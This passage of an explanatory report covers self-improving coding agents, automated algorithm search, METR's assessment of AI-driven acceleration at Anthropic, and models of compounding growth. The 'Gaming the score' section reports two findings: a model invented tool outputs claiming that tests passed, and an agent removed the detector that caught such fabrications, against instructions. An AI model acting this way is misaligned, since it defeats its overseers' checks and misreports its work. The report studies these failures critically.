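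Better models may also make some of this work unnecessary. The researchers note that newer models need simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but expect harder tasks to keep requiring things like external memory and advanced tools.

### Gaming the score

A system that relies on tests can find ways to pass them without doing what they are meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they asked the system to fix a fault. The fault was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given a very long text, sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and made up the output, including reports that all tests had passed.

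To detect this, the researchers' code recorded special markers whenever the agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations and making real calls. One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer catch them.

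The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this sort of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the code. They read through the logs and changes from the main experiments and found no agents with memorised test answers, but the archive was small and the edits were modest. Inspecting thousands of larger changes by hand would be much harder, and if one agent cheated on its test, a self-improving system would go on to build new versions from that agent.

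### Changing how the search works

The Darwin Gödel Machine's language models stayed frozen throughout. The system also couldn't edit the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, or the step in which o1 decided what to improve. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the models for future work because of its cost, and warned that also evolving the search procedure could take exponentially more computation.

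Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, changed how the system chooses a parent. They argue that an agent's score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. An agent might solve many tasks but be bad at editing itself, while a weaker one might start a long line of improvements. Their system therefore judges an agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants:

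estimated potential = tasks passed by the whole family / tasks attempted by the whole family

Suppose agent A passes 12 of its 20 tasks, but its descendants pass only 15 of 60. The family's score is 27/80, or 34%. Agent B passes 8 of 20, but its descendants pass 36 of 60, so its family scores 44/80, or 55%. The system is more likely to choose B, although A does better on its own.

This measure had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The measures used by two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. The new system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop wasting computation on agents that keep failing.

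Its best agent solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the comparison, while neither earlier system got above 53.33%, and it used 2.38 times less computing time. SICA also ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. The reduction in computing time is more impressive than the lead in accuracy, since these percentages suggest a test of about 60 tasks, in which case the new system solved only two more than its closest rival. The researchers got a better result when they switched an agent developed with GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 and tested it on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, where it did as well as the best officially checked human-designed agents.

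Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of each family's potential could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. These assumptions remove much of what made the original machine hard to build, and the real system can only estimate each family's potential. The theorem gives a reason to consider descendants, but it doesn't prove that the system's edits are good.

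*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made more of the system editable. The original Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing itself. This makes sense when the task is programming, but an agent that learned to write better poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at changing its own code. A hyperagent is therefore a single program with a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program, including the meta agent's own code.

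The researchers tried this on coding, on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and on writing reward functions, code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that the robot can learn by reinforcement learning. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward that made the robot raise its body as high as possible.

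| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents without an editable meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

These are medians from five runs. Hyperagents did much better than the original system, but their lead over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant. The initial agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. On the robot task, the hyperagents usually wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the adapted version often got no further than a reward that made it stand tall.

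On the full Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. An editable meta agent therefore helped most where the original system's built-in instructions didn't suit the task.

The most direct test of whether the system got better at making improvements used a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. The researchers froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to improve a task agent. The initial meta agent produced a median gain of zero. Meta agents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards produced large gains, and after a further test the researchers attributed nearly all the benefit to the meta agent instead of the task agent that came with it. These meta agents had added features such as a permanent memory and a record of which changes had worked. The initial task agent again failed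 because of the format of its answers, so a meta agent could raise the score a lot by fixing the format. The test is still better evidence that the meta agents became better at improving task agents than a rising score on the original tasks would be.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the process accelerates itself. The language models were frozen, people set the tests, and the main experiments used a fixed rule for choosing parents. Other recent systems change other parts. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes *Red Queen Gödel Machine*, which evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent to give the agent extra feedback before the full test. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI improves its strategy for exploring possible changes by replaying past discoveries, but leaves the coding agent as it is.

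The latter paper also notes that a fixed program could simulate any of these systems by treating the agent's changing code as data, provided it had access to the same models and test results. Self-editing therefore doesn't let a machine compute anything that a fixed program couldn't compute in principle. It may still make a huge practical difference to how long the computation takes and whether anyone finds the right program.

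Jeff Clune, a co-author of both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that has raised more than $650 million to pursue such systems. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, a Der Spiegel article (Schlak, 2026), he puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He has a financial interest in the subject, but his estimates are more cautious than some of the industry's marketing.

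### Searching for better learning algorithms

A better scaffold gets more out of an existing model, but getting a better model usually requires a better network design, better data or a better training procedure. Researchers have been trying to automate the search for designs and procedures for about a decade.

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google introduced a form of neural architecture search in which one network proposed designs for another. The search space included the size of each layer and the connections between layers, among other choices. They trained each design on a set of small images and used its accuracy as the reward for the network that had proposed it. They needed thousands of training runs to find designs competitive with the best human designs. In a follow-up, Google researchers searched for a small building block and stacked many copies of it, and the resulting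 network also did very well on a much larger image collection. Later studies found that picking designs at random from such search spaces often worked nearly as well, so the people who had chosen the search space deserved much of the credit.

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, had a much broader search space. It started with empty programs and randomly added, removed or changed basic mathematical operations. The evaluator measured how well each program learned to classify small images. The search rediscovered simple neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with known refinements such as averaging the weights over time. The best program beat a simple hand-designed network and kept some of its advantage on other sets of images, but all these tasks were tiny. Rediscovering gradient descent through search was impressive, although it didn't produce a better way to train large models.

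Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a reinforcement-learning rule in DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025. In GRPO, this rule is a formula that people wrote, but in DiscoRL it is a second neural network. This network uses the agent's actions, predictions and rewards to compute what the agent's outputs should have been. The search space is the set of rules that the second network can represent.

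The researchers evaluated a rule by letting many agents learn with it and measuring their rewards. They then used gradient descent to change the rule so that agents would learn better, which required tracing how a small change to the rule would affect an agent's learning and then its later rewards. The rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat the leading human-designed rules on those games, and it also worked well in several environments that were not used to discover it. A rule discovered in a wider range of environments did better still. This is good evidence that a learned rule can apply beyond the tasks that produced it, but the experiments used game-playing agents, and it remains unclear whether the rule would help train a large language model.

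The idea of learning a learning rule is much older than DiscoRL. Ren and colleagues trace it to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Schmidhuber proposed evolving learning procedures and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed that the rule for changing a network's weights could have adjustable parameters. A learned optimizer applies this idea to gradient descent, using a trained network to decide how far to move each weight. In 2021, Luke Metz and colleagues had such optimizers train themselves. Their later system, VeLO, worked well on many small training tasks without manual tuning, but had trouble with models much larger than those used in its training.

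The latest work under this name, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), looks for a different type of optimizer, the black-box optimizer. Black-box optimizers try to find the best input to a function by testing inputs and observing the outputs, rather than using gradients to train neural networks. In this system, a neural network learns to control a simpler search method as it runs. The system searches over the optimizer's entire code, including the network, the search method and the procedure for training the network.

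A task agent edits this code, and a hyper agent edits both the task agent's instructions and its own. The system repeats this 100 times, choosing which version to edit by a rule borrowed from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The evaluator trains each new optimizer briefly and tests it on a set of mathematical functions. If lower values are better, the score is

score = (starting value − best value found) / (starting value − lowest possible value)

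An optimizer that starts at 100 and gets down to 20 on a function whose lowest value is 0 therefore scores 0.8.

Yu and colleagues report a "performance leap" of 121.7% over the best earlier optimizers on ordinary problems, 114.7% on problems with constraints and 104.3% on problems with several objectives. These figures are ambiguous. If the first is an increase, the best earlier optimizer must have scored below 0.46, since no score can exceed 1. If it is a ratio between the two scores, the increase was only about 22%. The system could also adapt its designs from one kind of problem to another. These results don't show whether the designs would help train larger neural networks, because black-box optimizers do a different job.

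Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a much simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a short program that trains a small language model. The agent can change almost anything in that program, including the network's design, the optimizer and the settings. Each experiment runs for five minutes on one graphics processor, and a fixed piece of code then measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the result improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries something else.

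Karpathy reported that in about two days an agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Many adjusted settings that he had overlooked or tuned badly. When he applied these changes to a model with twice as many layers, they still worked and together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. The larger model was still tiny compared with a commercial one, so this is encouraging but limited evidence that such discoveries carry over. Autoresearch also doesn't improve the agent that does the research, however good the small model gets.

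AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has been more directly useful for training large models. People mark the parts of a program that it may change, and Gemini models propose the edits. It can search for improvements to almost any code whose quality a computer can measure. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for that case. Google also reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

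AlphaEvolve improved a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small, heavily used program that runs on AI chips, and this one multiplies large matrices by splitting them into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for choosing the blocks, and its evaluator measured running time on matrix sizes taken from real use, with some sizes set aside for testing. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's training time by about 1%. The kernel was already in use on a large model, so there was no need to predict whether the improvement would carry over to one.

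Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He called verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems". Running time is about the easiest thing to verify. The results of five minutes of training are also easy to measure, but a change that looks good after five minutes might not help, or might even do harm, in a training run that lasts months.

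### Why a faster part may barely speed up the whole

A gain of 23% in one program became a gain of 1% in training because the kernel was only a small part of the process. If a share *s* of the total time benefits from an improvement, and that part becomes *k* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a process takes one unit of time, and an improvement makes a fraction s of that time k times shorter. The improved part now takes s/k and the rest still takes 1 − s, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/k). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

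The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took up. With a kernel 1.23 times as fast and a total time of 0.99, we have

(1 − s) + s/1.23 = 0.99

so s = 0.01/(1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.053. The kernel therefore took up about 5% of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it infinitely fast, training time would have fallen by only about 5%.

| Share of the process affected | That part is 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
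|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.82 times | 5.26 times | 10 times |

The first improvements to a small part of a process bring most of the possible gain. Making 5% of a process twice as fast saves about half as much time as an infinite speed-up would, and after that it makes more sense to work on something else.

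An automated search can do that. Autoresearch got its 11% from about 20 changes, averaging roughly 0.6% each, and none of them had to be a breakthrough. The formula limits the gain from improving one part, but not the gain from moving from part to part. The limit then comes from whatever the search can't reach, such as work with no quick evaluator or experiments that take a long time to run.

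## How much AI research AI now does

An automated search can speed up a kernel or tune a training script, but making a new language model takes many other kinds of work. Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its next model should train on more mathematics. Someone has to decide that the question is worth an experiment, write code to prepare the data, launch the training runs and watch them for faults, and work out whether a small rise in a test score means anything. AI now does much of the engineering and a growing share of running the experiments. People still choose most of the problems and have the final say on most of the results.

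### Engineering and experiments

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared software, was still above 80% at the end of November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The figure measures who wrote the code, not who had the idea for it or how useful it was. It also can't be used to work out how much the total amount of code has grown, since an 80% share would mean a fivefold increase if engineers still wrote as much by hand as they used to, but no increase if they wrote a fifth as much. We can't infer from either case how much faster the company's models are improving.

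OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports the rate at which agents complete research tasks on their own, with the tasks grouped by how long they would take a person.

| Time a person would need | Estimated success in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also depend on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. This last figure is compatible with Anthropic's 80% because the two companies are measuring different things, and an agent can write nearly all the code for a task but still need a person's help to complete it.

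In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported at the time that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. "Intern" seems about right, since the system can do useful work but needs someone to assign the work and help when it gets stuck.

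OpenAI's researchers use these agents heavily. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. This is good evidence that researchers value the agents, but only indirect evidence about the pace of research.

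### Choosing problems and judging results

Anthropic uses its R&D Automation Index to try to measure who directs its AI research and development. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they may have overstated or understated Claude's contribution, so we trust the direction of the change more than the exact percentage.

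The newsletter thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. He projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. This is a lot to conclude from a short series of ratings by the company's own models.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an independent test in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 were given research questions from two unpublished machine learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. The test covered only two projects, the original researchers may have preferred their own approach, and stronger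 models have come out since. Still, the result fits what the companies report about their own work: agents are much more reliable at carrying out a study than at deciding what would make it a good one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of this shows whether models are improving faster as a result. The most thorough attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

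A small METR team worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's list of what the team could see, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of how efficient the training methods had become, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

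METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail nearly everything on it and later ones get nearly everything right. The index deals with this by giving each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and choosing the values that best fit all the results. The basic formula is

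expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

where k is larger for benchmarks that separate strong and weak models more sharply. Suppose k is 0.2. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model 10 points above it should score 88%, and a model 10 points below should score 12%. Two models don't need to have taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

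On this scale, Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. The points have no natural unit, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the models become useful twice as quickly.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, also covers the company's unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

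More broadly, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. News reports and commentary give several other ranges, which measure different things. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives results from other analyses of the benchmarks, and Anthropic had published its own estimates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

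| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |

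The result depends a good deal on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently, since the bottom of the 1.1–2.9 range would mean that Anthropic had hardly sped up at all. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover this uncertainty. The figure of 1.4 suggests that Anthropic has sped up more than the industry as a whole, perhaps partly because it was catching up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

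METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* says that other causes, such as a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

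AI still contributes to AI research mostly as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions mattered less than this assistance, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

Outsiders can't check much of the assessment, which is its biggest weakness. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could state its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

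McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some details private, but the redactions leave very little public evidence for the most important causal claim.

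There is still some reason to trust METR's judgment. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's staff therefore weren't simply confirming what they already believed, and they continued to disagree among themselves, according to METR's account in uncutnews.ch's German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

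### A lasting acceleration or a single jump?

An index that rises unevenly can give very different growth rates depending on where an analyst divides the data. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* illustrated this by fitting one straight line to the earlier Anthropic models and another to the later ones, using two different dividing points.

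| Growth changes at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 comes almost entirely from a rise of about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. With so little data after the rise, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's progress had sped up permanently or one unusually good model had arrived early.

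With the later models added, a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress is still a defensible reading of the released models, but it doesn't fit once we include the unreleased ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) combined the two explanations, redrawing METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a growth rate 1.63 times as high afterwards, and found that this matched the data quite well. This informal reanalysis can't establish which explanation is right, but it does show that the same points are compatible with an acceleration noticeably smaller than 1.9.

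### Other causes of faster progress

A more serious objection is that Anthropic did speed up, but not because of AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points to an earlier acceleration at OpenAI. Around the middle of 2024, the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast, mostly because of OpenAI's models. Hardly anyone attributes this to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer.

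Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were on the rise. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, three of four measures of progress showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and two separate straight lines fitted them best. If AI were steadily speeding up its own development, we might expect a curve that keeps getting steeper, whereas a new training method could plausibly produce one change of slope.

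Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. They showed one of about the same size in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests it may have been the same change reaching Anthropic about a year later. If so, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, for the same ordinary reason.

METR's findings partly address this, because its team had data on the computing power used in different kinds of training and should have noticed if Anthropic had simply begun to expand its total training much faster. But Anthropic could also have learned to use reinforcement learning better, or moved computing power from one kind of training to another, without expanding the total any faster. The acceleration has lasted, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI's lasted too.

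The two accounts agree about late 2025 more than they seem to, because METR also thinks other causes mattered a great deal then. They disagree about 2026. OpenAI could provide a useful comparison, because its researchers now rely heavily on agents, and a second acceleration there would be hard to attribute to the reasoning models of 2024. nostalgebraist doesn't see one in the public scores, but those scores leave out unreleased models, and Anthropic's acceleration was much less clear until METR could include them. Without the redacted evidence, METR's 80% is best treated as an informed guess by people who have seen more than anyone else outside the company.

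### What the index leaves out

Anthropic's index could also rise faster than its models' real abilities. Developers know which benchmarks people pay attention to, and they can train on similar tasks without copying the test questions. METR says the index may overstate the acceleration partly because it focuses on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

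Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives some idea of how much a developer's priorities affect its models' scores. One general factor explains most of the differences between models across benchmarks, so a single number summarises a model reasonably well. But Epoch also found a second, weaker factor, with several Claude models from 2024 and 2025 at one end and models such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o at the other. According to Epoch, Anthropic seems to be giving Claude this profile on purpose. An index with more of the tasks Anthropic cares about would therefore tend to show Anthropic's models improving faster.

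The index may also understate the models' progress. METR found evidence that it had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects, and signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. Drawing on METR's separate tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

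In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from everyday work at OpenAI and Google. He argues that the tasks agents can handle in real research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest, and finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than forecast.

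Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published the same kind of detail, so his analysis doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate. OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly, more than doubling their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in seven months. Naam and METR are probably both right, and a doubled pace on well-specified tasks probably corresponds to a smaller gain on messy ones, though nobody has measured how much smaller.

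### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

A twelvefold gain for individuals can fit a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes a share *s* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the formula for partial speed-ups gives an overall doubling when

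(1 − s) + s/12 = 1/2

The solution is s = 6/11, so AI would have to affect about 55% of the work. The remaining 45% would take as long as it does now. It might include waiting for experiments to finish, deciding what to try next and agreeing on what the results mean.

By the same calculation, doubling the personal gain may have little effect on overall speed. If AI affects 55% of the work, a sixfold gain makes the whole process 1.83 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain makes it only twice as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the process would be only 2.2 times as fast. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take on more of the remaining work. If the twelvefold figure is right, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to AI affecting between 25% and 73% of the work.

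It may well be wrong. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. Employees can also use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Making ten extra charts in an afternoon greatly increases someone's output, but it may not speed up work on the next model.

Programmers can misjudge whether AI speeds up their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of an experiment METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

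Those programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are very weak by current standards, so the slowdown is almost no evidence of how much agents help researchers today. Their mistaken estimates are more relevant. They had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped at all, and there's no obvious reason to expect better tools to make such estimates more accurate.

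Anthropic had relied on a staff survey before, in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, since the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see.

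### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration taking place.

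Anthropic's position changed quickly after that, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows using documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. In one version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a new version on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met it. The company said it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

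Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. By METR's central figures, Anthropic is also very near the threshold. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a little short of a doubling, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

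Anthropic has a financial incentive to report faster progress, which makes its shares more attractive, but admitting that it has met the threshold commits it to precautions and invites regulation. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise very critical of Anthropic, notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That makes the November filing somewhat more credible than an ordinary announcement, although a statement about expected models is hard to prove false. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its safety policy.

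On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI can't yet build its successor without human involvement but may be able to soon. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule suggests that the company expects a new model's help to make a real difference within weeks. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that outsiders can't tell whether it follows the rule.

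## Whether the improvements compound

Even if AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, the pace won't necessarily keep rising. Suppose AI software now doubles in efficiency every 12 months. A one-off speed-up might cut the doubling time to six months, where it would stay. In steady growth, the doubling time stays the same because AI gets better at research just fast enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each doubling takes less time than the one before, even if the company adds no more people or chips.

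The condition about people and chips makes Anthropic's acceleration hard to interpret. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but progress may still have needed computation to grow at its usual rate, so we can't tell from METR's result what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the feedback loop that could sustain an acceleration. Better AI adds to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Leading AI companies now employ only thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold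 error either way, and they assume that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models.

### A simple growth model

Let A be the level of AI software and R the total research effort so far. The simplest model is

A = R^r

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software quality (A) doubles when total research effort (R) doubles once. If r is 1.5, doubling R makes the software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as good.

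Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows at a rate proportional to A.

For A to double, R has to become 2^(1/r) times as large. The next doubling multiplies R by the same factor from a higher starting point, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did. The AI workforce does this research twice as fast, which gives

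time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6.0 months |

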